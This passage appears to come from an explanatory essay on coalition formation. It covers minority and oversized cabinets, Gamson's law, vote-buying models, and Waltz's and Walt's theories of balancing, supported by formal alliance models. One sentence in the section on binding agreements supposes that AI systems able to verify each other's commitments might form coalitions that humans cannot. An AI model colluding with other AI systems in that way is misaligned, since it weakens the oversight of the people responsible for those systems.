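Minority cabinets are a bigger problem for Riker's theory than oversized ones. In his terms, a losing coalition has taken the whole prize even though the parties outside it have the votes to take it back. Thürk and Stecker (2023), in *Flexibel, stabil und effektiv?*, find that about a third of governments in established parliamentary democracies are minority governments. Across the 30 countries they examined, the share rose from about 25 per cent in the 1980s to more than 33 per cent in the 2010s. Improta's figure of 24 per cent is lower, probably because his data go back to 1945 and leave out countries such as New Zealand. Minority cabinets are the norm in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand. In Germany, Finland, Luxembourg and Malta, no national election between 1980 and 2023 led to a minority cabinet.

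Kaare Strøm gave the standard explanation in 1990. He argued that a party may do better by staying out of the cabinet, because governing loses votes and an opposition party can often influence policy anyway, for example through parliamentary committees. Later research supports the claim about votes. Thürk and Stecker cite an analysis of 971 elections in 74 countries in which governing parties lost 4 per cent of the vote on average, and other work shows that junior partners suffer an additional loss. The claim about policy influence has less support, since a cross-national study found no correlation between strong committees and minority governments.

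Constitutional rules also affect the size of cabinets. In some countries a new government must win an absolute majority before it takes office, while in others it can start work as long as no majority votes against it. In 26 European democracies since 1946, minority governments were 17 per cent more likely where a new government did not need an absolute majority.

The position of the largest party also affects the size of the cabinet. A centre party with 40 seats might face 30 on its left and 30 on its right. Its opponents have 60 seats but can't agree on a government of their own, so the centre party can govern alone and look for votes on either side. Crombez found that in eleven democracies, as the largest party grows and moves towards the centre, the typical cabinet changes from an oversized coalition to a minimal winning one, and then to a minority government. On this view, a minority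 cabinet is a sign that the largest party is strong, not that the parties have failed to agree.

Some minority governments often lose votes in parliament. Between 1982 and 1988, a centre-right minority government in Denmark lost more than 100 votes but stayed in office. Most were on foreign policy, which it treated as secondary. Other minority governments have a permanent partner party outside the cabinet. In New Zealand, the partner signs an agreement to support the government on confidence votes and the budget, and gets policy concessions in return. The share of minority cabinets with a formal support partner rose from 6 per cent in the 1970s to 65 per cent in the 2010s.

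In *It's time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability*, Krauss and Thürk compared how long 471 governments in 30 countries had lasted since 1977. Minority cabinets with a written, public support agreement survived as long as majority cabinets, while those without one fell sooner.

The number of minority governments therefore depends on which parties count as members of the coalition. Improta counts only parties that hold ministries. If parties that have promised to keep the government in office also count, many minority cabinets belong to a majority coalition, and some of those coalitions would be minimal winning. Riker could fairly call the policy concessions to these supporting parties side payments. But he would then have to accept that parties sometimes prefer policy to ministries, and when they do, counting ministries doesn't show who has won.

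### Carrying a partner too many

Riker himself argued that leaders form oversized coalitions because they are unsure of their support. This explains less about cabinets, because everyone knows how many seats each party has, although leaders may doubt whether all their members will vote as told. Crombez lists more specific reasons, which cover only some of the cases. Belgian cabinets have needed special majorities to amend the constitution, and many countries formed governments of national unity just after the Second World War.

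In 1986, Gregory Luebbert proposed a more general reason for cabinets to include more parties than they need for a majority. In a minimal winning coalition, any partner can bring down the government by walking out, so any partner can demand concessions. If the cabinet has a spare partner, no single party can do this.

Crombez turned the idea into a model with three parties, none of which has a majority. The largest party proposes a government. If it takes one partner, that partner can later withdraw and force a confidence vote. If the government falls, each party's chance of forming the next one equals its share of seats, so the partner may well think the risk worthwhile. If both smaller parties are in the cabinet and one leaves, the largest can reshuffle the government with the other. Neither therefore has a reason to leave, and the largest party can offer them less. Crombez acknowledges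 that this result assumes the two smaller parties cannot make a deal with each other before the reshuffle.

A spare partner provides this protection only if its seats can replace another partner's. In the four-party example, a cabinet of A, C and D keeps its majority whichever of them leaves. A cabinet of A, B and C is also oversized, but it loses its majority if either A or C leaves, because B has too few seats to make up the loss. Luebbert's argument can therefore explain only the first cabinet, and Axelrod's only the second. A count that classes both as "oversized" can't show which argument is right.

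Volden and Carrubba (2004), in *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested five theories against one another on data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998.

| When oversized cabinets should form | The reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When coalition bargains are hard to maintain | A partner that has got what it wanted may desert before the others get theirs | Supported |
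| When the largest party is small and far from the centre | Its partners have more to gain by bringing the government down | Mixed support |
| When existing policy is extreme | More parties want to change it, so their support costs less | Not supported |
| When the cabinet needs a majority in the upper house too | A party that is surplus in one chamber may be necessary in the other | Not supported |
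| When a small party stands between two necessary ones | Neighbours find it easier to govern together | Such cabinets exist, but apparently for other reasons |

The best-supported theory was Volden and Carrubba's own, published four years earlier. That is a reason for some caution, though they tested it against its competitors, which few others had done. Both their theory and Crombez's, the second in the table, treat a surplus partner as insurance against desertion, so the evidence on the whole favours insurance over ideology as the reason for oversized cabinets.

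### When a rival can bribe members

A partner may also desert because an outsider has made it a better offer. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a contest between two vote buyers. The sponsor wants a proposal to pass and makes offers first. The rival sees those offers and gets a last chance to break up the sponsor's majority.

Suppose there are five voters, three votes are enough to win, and the rival has 60 to spend. The voters don't care about the proposal and side with whoever offers them more, or with the sponsor if the offers are equal. The rival can then win any voter the sponsor offers nothing by paying a tiny amount.

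If the sponsor bribes three of the five voters, the rival gets the other two almost free and needs only one more. The rival could spend its whole budget of 60 on any one of the three, so the sponsor has to offer 60 to each, which costs 180. If the sponsor bribes four, the rival has to win back two, so offers of 30 each are enough and the total is 120. If the sponsor bribes all five, the rival has to win back three, so offers of 20 each are enough and the total is 100. Bribing all five costs 80 less than bribing three because the two extra voters reduce the bribe the sponsor has to offer each of the others.

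The saving is much larger in a big assembly. With 101 indifferent voters and the same rival, bribing a bare majority of 51 would cost 3,060, and bribing everybody about 119.

In this model, an extra member still has a claim on the winnings but reduces the total payment the others require by more than that claim, which reverses Riker's conclusion. His conclusion holds again when voters dislike the proposal enough. Each of the five might then need some compensation just to become indifferent, on top of the payment that keeps the rival away.

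| Compensation needed per voter | Cost of three votes | Cost of four | Cost of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 120 | **100** |
| 30 | 270 | **240** | 250 |
| 70 | **390** | 400 | 450 |

With five voters, a bare majority is the cheapest coalition when the compensation each voter requires exceeds the rival's whole budget, here 60. It is also the cheapest when there is no rival and every vote costs something. Riker's conclusion is therefore most likely to hold when partners are expensive to win over and no rival can afford to lure them away.

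Groseclose and Snyder thought that these conditions would seldom hold, so they expected minimal winning coalitions to be rare. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) worked out exactly when bare majorities and coalitions of all members form, and showed that one of their conditions was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) replied, accepting the correction but arguing that Banks's results strengthened their general claim.

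Economists have also objected to the order of play, since nothing obvious stops a rival from making offers at the same time as the sponsor. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) tested both sequential and simultaneous offers, with students as the buyers and seven computer-controlled legislators. When the sponsor moved first, the students bought more than a bare majority, and they bribed fewer legislators when those legislators were hostile to the proposal. The model predicts that sponsors will bribe more legislators when the rival is richer. They did so when the legislators were nearly indifferent but not when they were hostile, partly because about a third of the sponsors gave up and offered nothing. Most of these patterns also appeared when both sides moved at once, but the model predicted behaviour less well.

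The model is about individual votes, whereas a cabinet usually has only a few parties of very different sizes, so a party leader can't make the enormous savings of the 101-voter case. But as in the model, a partner can demand a lot in return for its loyalty when its departure alone would bring down the government. This is Luebbert's argument again, with a rival outside the cabinet providing the temptation.

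### Who gets the ministries

In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson suggested that coalition partners expect to share the winnings in proportion to the resources they contribute. In 1973 Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested this on European cabinets and found that parties' shares of ministries closely matched their shares of the cabinet's seats in parliament. Political scientists now call this pattern Gamson's law. If A and C formed a cabinet with 20 ministries, A would get 11 and C would get 9. If they brought in B, A would get about 9, B about 3 and C about 8. In the German cabinet of 2005, the Christian Democrats had 226 seats in parliament and the Social Democrats 222, and each side took eight cabinet posts, including the chancellor's.

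Müller and colleagues cite a judgement that this is one of the strongest empirical relationships in the social sciences. Very small parties, however, tend to get slightly more than their share, as the weaker partners did in the landowner experiments, and parties that have long been out of office tend to accept less. Division is most proportional among parties that made a pact before the election, perhaps because the promise of a fair share gives each a reason to campaign hard for the others.

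The law divides ministries differently from what bargaining power would suggest. Any two of A, C and D have a majority, so in theory these three are equally strong and B has no power. Yet under the law B would get three ministries, and D would get more than C if they governed together. Laver and colleagues report that Paul Warwick and James Druckman found that seat numbers predicted the division of ministries better than theoretical voting weights did.

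Gamson's law supports one of the assumptions behind the smallest winning coalition, that a bigger partner takes a bigger share. It also means that a surplus partner leaves fewer ministries for the others. When B joins, A loses two ministries and C loses one. Since parties often accept this loss, they must gain something in return, such as insurance against desertion, a better policy or others to share the blame when the government becomes unpopular. Riker was largely right about the loss, but he left out these possible benefits.

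Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining model, described in the previous section, predicts instead that when three parties are equally likely to propose, the proposer keeps two-thirds of the ministries and gives one partner a third, whatever their sizes. Laver and colleagues tested this on governments in parliaments where only three parties had any bargaining weight, the case the model describes. They found that each governing party's share of ministries followed its share of seats. Proposers tended to get more only because they tended to be large, and a partner of the same size got just as much.

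Other researchers, using voting weights in place of seats, had reported a bonus for the proposer. Laver and colleagues object that records seldom show who the proposer was. For weeks after Germany's 2005 election, both Gerhard Schröder and Angela Merkel insisted on becoming chancellor, while their parties and two smaller ones explored possible coalitions. Scholars who label Merkel the proposer because she became chancellor are identifying the proposer from the outcome they are trying to explain.

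Newer models drop the assumption that only one party at a time can make offers. Bräuninger and Debus point to Germany in 2021, when the Greens and the Free Democrats first discussed with each other which larger party to govern with. In models by Gary Cox and by Armando Gomes that allow such free bargaining, going first brings no real advantage, and parties can be expected to get ministries in proportion to their seats.

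Gamson's law fits parliamentary systems less well outside Europe, and it fits worst where an elected president chooses the cabinet, since the president's own party usually takes more ministries than its share of seats would predict. A prime minister who keeps too many ministries risks losing a confidence vote, after which another party leader may get to form the government. A president does not need the legislature's confidence to stay in office, and nobody else can propose a cabinet. The advantage that Baron and Ferejohn predicted for the proposer is therefore easiest to find in presidential systems.

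## Balancing against power and against threat

Unlike a party, which can leave a cabinet if its partners cheat it, a state that joins a much stronger one may later be unable to leave. This danger is central to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the standard modern statement of balance-of-power theory.

Waltz argued that states have no authority above them, so each must look after itself, and that each wants above all to survive as an independent state. A partner strong enough to defeat the common enemy may be strong enough to dominate its allies afterwards. Waltz therefore concluded, "Secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side". They are safer there and their help is worth more, provided the side they join becomes strong enough to deter an attack.

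### Objections to each step

Anarchy is less complete than Waltz's argument assumes. Supporters of hegemonic stability theory hold that a benevolent hegemon can keep the peace among weaker states, much as a government would. Critics usually reply that nobody can make the hegemon continue. McCallion points out that the United States spends twice as much on defence as all its NATO allies combined, although its economy is about the same size as theirs. The allies can count on this spending only while American voters are willing to pay for it. But that may be for decades, and in the meantime Waltz's theory is a poor guide to how the allies treat one another.

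Some governments want other things more than survival. East Germany chose in 1990 to dissolve itself into West Germany, and Hitler gambled his country's existence on conquest. Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states often join the stronger side for a share of the gains. Waltz could be defended on the grounds that states which ignore the balance of power tend to suffer for it, as Nazi Germany did. But this defence is partly circular, because a reckless state suffers only if others combine against it, which is what the theory is supposed to establish.

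Stephen Walt, who had been Waltz's student, wrote in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that joining the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". Yet a strong state across an ocean may be far less dangerous than a weaker one next door. Waltz could answer that a prudent government prepares for a state's power because its intentions can change with one election, while its power changes slowly. But that answer doesn't address distance, which elections can't change. The objection about distance seems to me the most damaging of the four, and Walt later built his own theory on it.

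A state may want the weaker side to win and still not join it. Every threatened state gains if somebody stops the hegemon, so each has a reason to let the others go first. William Wohlforth (2002), in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World*, gives the example of Europe in May 1811. Five coalitions against France had failed, each after at least one member hid from Napoleon or went over to him. Russia, the only empire besides Britain still free to oppose him, was helping him against Britain. The sixth coalition formed only after Napoleon invaded Russia and events there and in Spain showed that France was weaker than the other powers had thought. Prussia and Austria joined in 1813, when they could expect to be on the winning side, which looks at least as much like bandwagoning as balancing.

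### Balancing as a choice and balance as a result

Defenders of Waltz can fairly reply that Napoleon lost, and Waltz's main claim was about such results. He compared states to firms in a market, which each seek a profit and together produce a price that none of them chose. In the same way, states that seek their own safety can produce a balance even if none of them wants one. In 1939 Stalin made a pact with Hitler, and for nearly two years the Soviet Union helped Germany, supplying it with raw materials. The Soviet Union went to war with Germany only when Germany invaded it in June 1941. It then had the largest army in the coalition that formed and destroyed the strongest power in Europe.

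Other states have deliberately aimed at a balance. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau called a state that supports whichever coalition is weaker the "holder of the balance". McCallion's main example is Britain, which repeatedly helped stop a single land power from dominating Europe and then threatening Britain. The Channel protected Britain from attack while it chose a side, and it wanted no territory on the Continent.

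These two claims need different evidence. Records of alliances can show whether states choose to balance, but the claim about results depends on whether any one power ends up dominating the rest. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990), noted that Waltz's theory was about the international system and that predicting what a particular state will do requires adding to it. Waltz conceded after the Cold War that his theory could predict that a balance would return but not when. Without a date, the claim about results is very hard to refute.

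A test that counts only alliances also misses internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces. This can be slower than gaining allies because forces take years to build, but a state commands its own forces, whereas allies may not turn up. During the Cold War the United States could not match Soviet troop numbers in Europe, so it invested in nuclear weapons and other advanced technology. Arming can also backfire if a rival mistakes a defensive build-up for preparation to attack and arms in response, a spiral that scholars call the security dilemma.

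Wohlforth looked for both kinds of balancing against the United States in the decade after the Soviet collapse and found neither. In 2000 the United States spent $281 billion on defence, while Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Japan together spent about $214 billion. Most of the major powers had cut their military budgets since 1991, and none of their partnerships came close to matching American strength.

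### Walt's four parts of threat

In his book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt agreed with Waltz that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning but argued that states balance against threats, of which power is only one part. The four parts are:

- Aggregate power: a state's total resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces.
- Proximity: how near it is, since power is harder to use at a distance. McCallion notes that NATO's eastern members tend to fear Russia more than its western members do.
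- Offensive capability: its means of attacking other states' territory. An army built for invasion is more threatening than one of the same size built to hold fortresses.
- Perceived intentions: what other governments believe it wants to do.

Walt gave no formula for combining the sources of threat. In the earlier example of three powers, A, B and C, with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, Waltz's theory predicts that B and C will ally against A. But suppose B borders C, has an army built for invasion and claims some of C's land, while A is overseas and claims nothing. Walt's theory then predicts that C will ally with A. C would be joining the strongest power, but in Walt's terms it would still be balancing, because the threat comes from B.

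Western Europe faced much the same choice after the Second World War. In 1950, according to Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), the United States produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent. The United States also had far superior naval and air power and a clear lead in deliverable atomic weapons. If secondary states join the weaker side, the West Europeans should have sided with Moscow, or at least kept their distance from Washington. Instead, ten European countries founded NATO with the United States and Canada in 1949. The Soviet Union was the weaker superpower but the more threatening one, because its army was in the middle of Germany and it had installed communist governments across eastern Europe.

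A defender of Waltz could measure power within Europe alone, where the Soviet Union had the strongest army. That is reasonable, but it brings in distance, which is already one of Walt's four components of threat. A better defence is that Waltz's theory is mainly about great powers, and the two great powers of 1950 did balance against each other. On that reading, however, the theory makes no firm prediction about France or Italy.

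Walt applied the same reasoning to the First World War. Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the United States joined and Russia dropped out, the share of Germany's opponents rose to 51.7 per cent. The United States had joined the side that already produced more. Walt's explanation is that Germany's aggressive conduct made it more dangerous than its resources alone would have.

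Whether states usually balance or bandwagon matters a great deal for policy. If they bandwagon, each conquest makes the next one easier, though the resulting empire is fragile because a minor defeat can lead many of its allies to desert. American leaders often assumed during the Cold War that states bandwagon. Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, warned that peace would collapse if other countries discovered that America's pledge was worthless. If states balance, a defeat in one place should lead other threatened states to do more for their own defence, and the United States could have been much calmer about Vietnam.

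### When weak states give in

Walt allowed for exceptions. Wikisum's summary of his book lists three circumstances that favour bandwagoning: the state is much weaker than the power threatening it, it has no allies, or a war is already under way. A very weak state adds little to a defensive coalition and may be the first to suffer for joining it. A state without allies may achieve nothing by resisting. Once a war has begun, a state may see who will win and want to be on good terms with the winner.

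Iran in 1946 was weak, bordered the Soviet Union and had no firm promise of help. After the war, Soviet troops had stayed in the north, where Azerbaijani and Kurdish separatists had set up republics with Soviet support. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, went to Moscow and rejected Stalin's offer of a partial withdrawal. He then agreed to an oil deal on condition that all Soviet troops leave and that parliament approve it. Parliament later rejected the deal. The troops left in May, but the two republics remained. In August Qavam brought three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. In October the Shah had him expel them, and before the end of the year Iranian troops retook Azerbaijan.

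The United States had offered little beyond advice to rely on the United Nations. It announced a modest sale of military equipment on 28 October, eleven days after the Shah ordered the expulsion. Walt concluded that American credibility had little to do with Iran's decision to balance. The case supports his claim that states usually balance, but it also counts against his list of exceptions, because a weak state with no reliable ally resisted. Other accounts credit the American ambassador, who privately urged the Iranians to act. Anyone classifying Iran's policy in August, when an oil deal was pending and communists were in the cabinet, might well have called it bandwagoning.

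### Buck-passing, hedging and soft balancing

A buck-passer wants the threatening power stopped but leaves others to do it. Britain in the 1930s is hard to classify because it both balanced and passed the buck. It rearmed, spending heavily on aircraft, but until early 1939 it avoided preparing a large army to fight on the Continent and relied on France to hold Germany there. Christensen and Snyder explain such buck-passing by the belief that defenders had the advantage, which made it seem safe to let France face the first attack. A data set that gives each state one label per year would omit either Britain's balancing or its buck-passing.

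Buck-passing can also be a sensible strategy for a state separated from its rivals by an ocean. Mearsheimer and Walt (2016), in *Offshore Balancing*, urged the United States to let other countries take the lead in checking rising powers and to step in only when necessary. This counts as balancing only if the United States would step in early enough to make a difference.

Hedging between rival powers is hard to tell from balancing when a state faces two threats. In the 1980s Saudi Arabia and its smaller Gulf neighbours feared revolutionary Iran, so they helped to finance Iraq's war against it. They also distrusted Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, and as a precaution they formed the Gulf Cooperation Council together and moved closer to the United States. Most of what they did was aimed at one threat or the other, so it is closer to balancing twice than to hedging, although it resembles hedging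 because they backed Iraq while preparing for it to turn on them. Their distrust proved justified when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Soft balancing means obstructing a strong state by diplomatic or economic means, without arms or a military alliance. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, and the United States and Britain dropped the resolution and invaded without it. This opposition was soft balancing if the three governments were trying to restrain American power, but if they simply thought the war was a mistake, they might have opposed it just as firmly had a weaker country proposed it. Obstruction is also weak evidence of balancing when the obstructing state gives up almost nothing by it. Wohlforth was already sceptical of such labels before the Iraq dispute. He described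 many of the gestures of the 1990s as "prestige balancing", a way for governments to distance themselves from Washington with little sacrifice, and observed that Russia worked closely with the United States straight after the attacks of September 2001.

### Measuring threat before the alliance forms

Critics complain that Walt's theory can explain anything. If a state allies against its neighbour, it must have felt threatened, and if it doesn't, it must have thought the neighbour's intentions harmless. Walt replied that the balance of threats is hard to measure, but so is the balance of power. This reply partly misses the point, because a researcher can count factories and soldiers without knowing who allied with whom, but may be tempted to infer perceived intentions from the alliance itself.

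The slow response to Nazi Germany shows how easily this happens. Walt says the delay ended once events had dispelled any confusion about Hitler's aims. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit a response at any date. To test it, a researcher would need to find evidence of what each government believed about Germany in, say, 1935, and predict that government's policy from that evidence alone.

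Evidence of a threat is also less reliable when it comes from a government seeking protection, which has a reason to exaggerate. In 1943, three years before the crisis over Azerbaijan, the Shah told American officials that a guarantee from them would help against "the ever-growing Soviet threat". The date is early enough, but he was speaking to the people whose protection he wanted. Walt quotes a French official at the World Bank in the early Cold War who said that the "Communist danger" was bringing Europe American help and that the scare had to continue. Internal assessments that a government never meant its allies to read are better evidence, as are troop deployments and territorial claims, which researchers can record without relying on what governments say.

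A good test also needs a case in which balancing against power and balancing against threat would lead a state to different partners. China's realignment after its break with the Soviet Union is one. Robert Keohane, in *Neorealism and World Politics* (1986), suggested that balance-of-power theory could have alerted American policymakers in the 1950s to the likelihood of a split, which they overlooked because they gave ideology too much weight. Either theory can explain the split, but Walt's better explains why China then moved towards the United States, the stronger superpower, and so made the imbalance of power worse. The Soviet Union had been massing troops along the Chinese border for years, and the two armies fought there in 1969, while the United States was beginning to withdraw from Vietnam. These events were on record before President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, so a researcher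 could have measured the change in threat without knowing which side China would take.

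## When joining the weaker side is rational

Waltz argued, without a formal model, that secondary states are safer on the weaker side. Formal models show what assumptions this conclusion requires. Suppose that four powers, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of all resources, and that any coalition with more than 50 per cent can defeat the rest and take everything they have. The smallest winning coalition is A and D, with 55 per cent. If partners share in proportion to what they bring, as governing parties roughly do with ministries, both do best in this coalition. A would get 73 per cent, more than it could get with B or C. D would get 27 per cent, compared with 25 if it joined B and C to defeat A. The size principle therefore predicts a coalition of A and D, while balancing theory predicts one of B, C and D.

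### Can A be held to its promise?

Once A and D have beaten B and C, A holds 73 and needs no partner. It can then take D's 27 as well, and if D expects this, the offer is worth nothing to D. If B, C and D defeat A, they end up with about 42, 33 and 25, and none can beat the other two combined. B and C could still combine against D, but that would leave C alone with a stronger B, which would probably attack it next. C therefore has good reason to refuse, which makes D's 25 fairly safe.

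D faces a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. A may sincerely make the promise, but its next government may not feel bound by it.

If D is certain of getting 25 with B and C, it should join A only if the chance that A will keep its word is above 92 per cent. The threshold falls to just over 55 per cent if B, C and D would merely deter A and keep what they already have, because D would then be comparing A's promise with its present 15. Both figures assume that D cares only about its average share. A state that puts survival first, as Waltz assumed states do, would want better odds.

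A could offer D an even split, 50 each, so that neither could defeat the other. But each would have to trust the other not to seize its half of the conquests first, and nobody can measure power that precisely.

Parties in a cabinet are in a much better position. If the four numbers were seats in a parliament, A could take 73 per cent of the ministries and still have only 40 seats, so it would need D's votes as much as before. A party can't turn ministries into seats before the next election, whereas a state can soon use conquered land and industry to supply an army. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, traced the problem with Riker's argument to this difference. He objected to the unstated assumption that coalition agreements are enforceable, not to the zero-sum assumption that other critics had attacked.

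Savic and Shirkey argue in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017) that all balancing results from commitment problems. Balancing is expensive, and no state wants to be its target, so both sides would gain from a bargain in which the rising state took a limited amount and stopped. But the rising state can't bind itself to stop, and its promise to do so isn't convincing because an aggressive state would have every reason to make the same promise. If China could irrevocably renounce its territorial ambitions in the South China Sea, countries in the region would, in their view, have little reason to give up closer trade with China in order to balance against it.

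Balancing probably doesn't always depend on a commitment problem. Gallop (2016) modelled bargaining among three players and found that, even without a commitment problem, their preferences can be too far apart for any agreement to keep all of them from fighting. Gallop studied war, not balancing, but a state that expects such a war has a reason to arm and look for allies, however trustworthy its rivals are.

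### How a threatened state can buy its survival

Waltz's claim that no state ends up dominating the others needs a separate argument, which Ordeshook, Niou and Rose supplied in *The Balance of Power* (1989). They say an international system has system stability when no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. Resource stability is more demanding, because it requires that the distribution of wealth and power change only when some economies do better than others. A system in which states keep losing provinces but never disappear has system stability without resource stability.

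In the simplest version of the theory, each state fights with its resources and wants more of them, and nobody enforces agreements. A coalition with more than half of the total resources can take everything from the rest, and a state with exactly half can't be beaten.

Survival then depends on whether a state is essential, meaning it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. A, B, C and D are all essential if they hold 40, 25, 20 and 15. If they held 40, 30, 25 and 5, D would not be essential, because any two of the others would have a majority and adding D could never turn a losing group into a winning one. The others could divide D's resources without losing a partner any of them might later need.

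An essential state can save itself by giving resources to an attacker. Suppose there are only three states, A, B and C, with resources of 120, 100 and 80, or 300 in all. A and B threaten to destroy C and divide its resources so that each of them has 150. C responds by giving 30 to A, which leaves the three with 150, 100 and 50. A now has as much as the attack would have given it, without a fight. B will not help A take any more, because with anything over 150 A could conquer them both. B also does not dare attack C alone, because A could join in and pass 150. C therefore survives. It would have had to give up 50 to raise B to 150, so it loses less by giving resources to the stronger attacker.

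The inessential state in the previous example has no such escape. Its entire 5 would raise the largest power only from 40 to 45.

C survives by making the strongest state stronger. This is appeasement, and it looks more like bandwagoning than balancing. The model therefore supports Waltz's claim that no state comes to dominate, but gives little support to his claim that secondary states flock to the weaker side.

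The result also requires the payment to be exact and immediate. Wagner pointed out that it fails if B can make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete, because B and C would then both prefer to join against A if it tried to accept C's gift. So a slow transfer leads to ordinary balancing instead of appeasement. Provinces and factories, unlike money, can't be transferred in a day, which favours balancing in most of the cases historians study.

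Growth is another difficulty. If A's economy grows by 2 per cent the next year and the other two by 1 per cent, A will have 153 against their 151.5, and C's payment will have protected it for only a year. The book's full theory allows for growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, addressed the older question of whether states need economic ties and institutions to restrain them. They specified the order of moves, allowed no outside enforcement and found at least one possible world in which a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty. They compared this world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Their result proves only that anarchy need not destroy states, not that states usually survive it.

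### Why three states are safer than four

Wagner's own model leaves out gifts. States direct their forces at one another, and an attacker that meets no resistance absorbs its victim's resources over time. Suppose A and B attack C, and C uses all its forces against B, so A gains ground unopposed. As A's resources approach 150, B has to stop attacking C, or A will soon be able to conquer them both. C loses resources but survives because its enemies could not trust each other to divide it. Wagner suggested that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

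He found that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable when one state's gain is always another's loss. Three is the most stable number, contrary to much of the earlier literature, including Waltz, who preferred two. Two states are safe from each other only if they are exactly equal, so in a system of three, an attacker that helps to eliminate another state will probably be left vulnerable to its partner. A system of four can lose a member more easily, because the three that remain may be safe from one another. With the original holdings of 40, 25, 20 and 15, A, B and C could divide D's resources in proportion and end up with about 47, 29 and 24, leaving none of them with a majority. These results assume that no state starts with more than half of the resources, since such a state needs no partner and has nobody to fear.

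Motin's *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds, from three ancient cases, that systems of three great powers are more warlike than those with two or with many. This is consistent with Wagner, because states can fight for decades without any of them disappearing. In Motin's cases the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, as both balancing theory and the size principle predict. In China in the third century AD, for example, Shu and Wu held off the stronger Wei for a time. Wei conquered Shu in 263, and Wei's successor conquered Wu in 280. By then the northern state probably had more than half the resources, so the condition for Wagner's result no longer held.

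Wagner also concluded that binding agreements may make the system less stable. If A and B could sign an enforceable treaty to end up with 150 each, neither would have to spare C. Khovanskaya, Egorov and Sonin (2010) found in *A Model of Balance of Power When N>2* that even temporary binding agreements allow a minimal coalition to form and destroy the stability of a large one. The lack of enforcement, which most writing on international cooperation treats as a misfortune, protects a state that its neighbours might carve up. That protection might not exist among AI systems able to verify each other's commitments.

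### Waiting while the others fight

In these models the larger side always wins. The political scientist Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) instead analyses a third state's choice when war is costly and its outcome uncertain. When one state attacks another, the third can wait, balance by helping the victim or bandwagon by helping the attacker. The survivors then bargain over what is left, knowing what each could expect from another war. Joining the stronger side improves the third state's chance of winning, but a stronger partner can demand more afterwards.

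In a simplified example, A, B and C again hold 120, 100 and 80. A attacks B, and C has to decide whether to join either side. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength in the fight, and that the winners take everything and divide it in proportion to their strengths. If C helps B, they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, and C would then hold 133 of the 300, which averages 80. If C helps A, they have a two in three chance of winning, and C would then hold 120, which also averages 80. If C waits, it will face a winner with 220, and its expected holdings are still 80. A is a stronger partner than B but would take a larger share of the winnings, and these two effects cancel exactly. Any loss from joining the war therefore makes waiting the best choice.

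However, forces may be more effective together than apart. Suppose the odds of winning depend on the square of each side's strength, so that an army twice as large as its opponent wins four times out of five. The table shows C's average final holdings before any losses from fighting.

| C's choice | Odds follow strength | Odds follow its square, and allies keep to the agreed split | Odds follow its square, and allies get what they could win from each other by force |
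|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| Help B (balance) | 80 | 92 | **81** |
| Help A (bandwagon) | 80 | **96** | 74 |

Waiting would now leave C far too weak to resist a winner with 220. The better side to join still depends on whether A will keep its promise to respect the agreed split. If it will, C does slightly better by bandwagoning. If force will settle the split, C does better with B, the weaker partner.

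Waiting becomes attractive again when war is very destructive. If war destroys half of what every participant holds, the winner of a war between A and B is left with 110. C, with its 80 intact, can then expect about 66, compared with only about 41 if it helps B. Stalin seems to have waited for this reason in 1939, expecting Germany and the Western powers to exhaust each other. But France fell in six weeks, leaving him to face a stronger Germany.

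Powell found no general tendency to balance. Whether a state balances depends on the costs of fighting and on how much its forces add to its partner's, neither of which Waltz specifies in his argument. States may also delay balancing. Savic and Shirkey describe balancing as accepting a definite loss now to avoid a larger but uncertain one later. In their models, states are more likely to delay balancing than to pass the buck, contrary to the usual explanation of the 1930s, which emphasises buck-passing. Uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities also causes them more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions.

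### Attacking a coalition before it forms

A state that decides to balance also risks being attacked by the target before the alliance is ready. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, treat this as a commitment problem, because the balancers can't credibly promise not to demand more from the target once their alliance is in force. They can, however, make concessions while they are still building it.

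Their model implies a limit on how fast the allies can complete their alliance without provoking war. Suppose the target could expect to win half of what is in dispute if it went to war today, but only 30 per cent once the alliance is in force, and that it values each year at 90 per cent of the year before. Even if the allies concede everything in the meantime, the target will stay at peace only if the chance of their completing the alliance in any given year is below about 28 per cent. If the alliance shifted power less, they could complete it faster.

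The allies may therefore do better with a weaker or slower alliance. Benson and Smith's main example is the 1990 negotiation over a united Germany's membership in NATO. The Soviet Union received large loans, and the agreement limited NATO troops and set a timetable for Soviet forces to leave.

Preventive attacks on alliances are rare. Benson and Smith found little evidence of them in wars between 1817 and 2007, partly, they argue, because the alliances that most alarm a target are those that can be completed quickly, which leaves the target little time to act. Many scholars think Communist China attacked Nationalist-held islands in 1954 to block the Nationalists' alliance with the United States, but the attack failed to prevent it.

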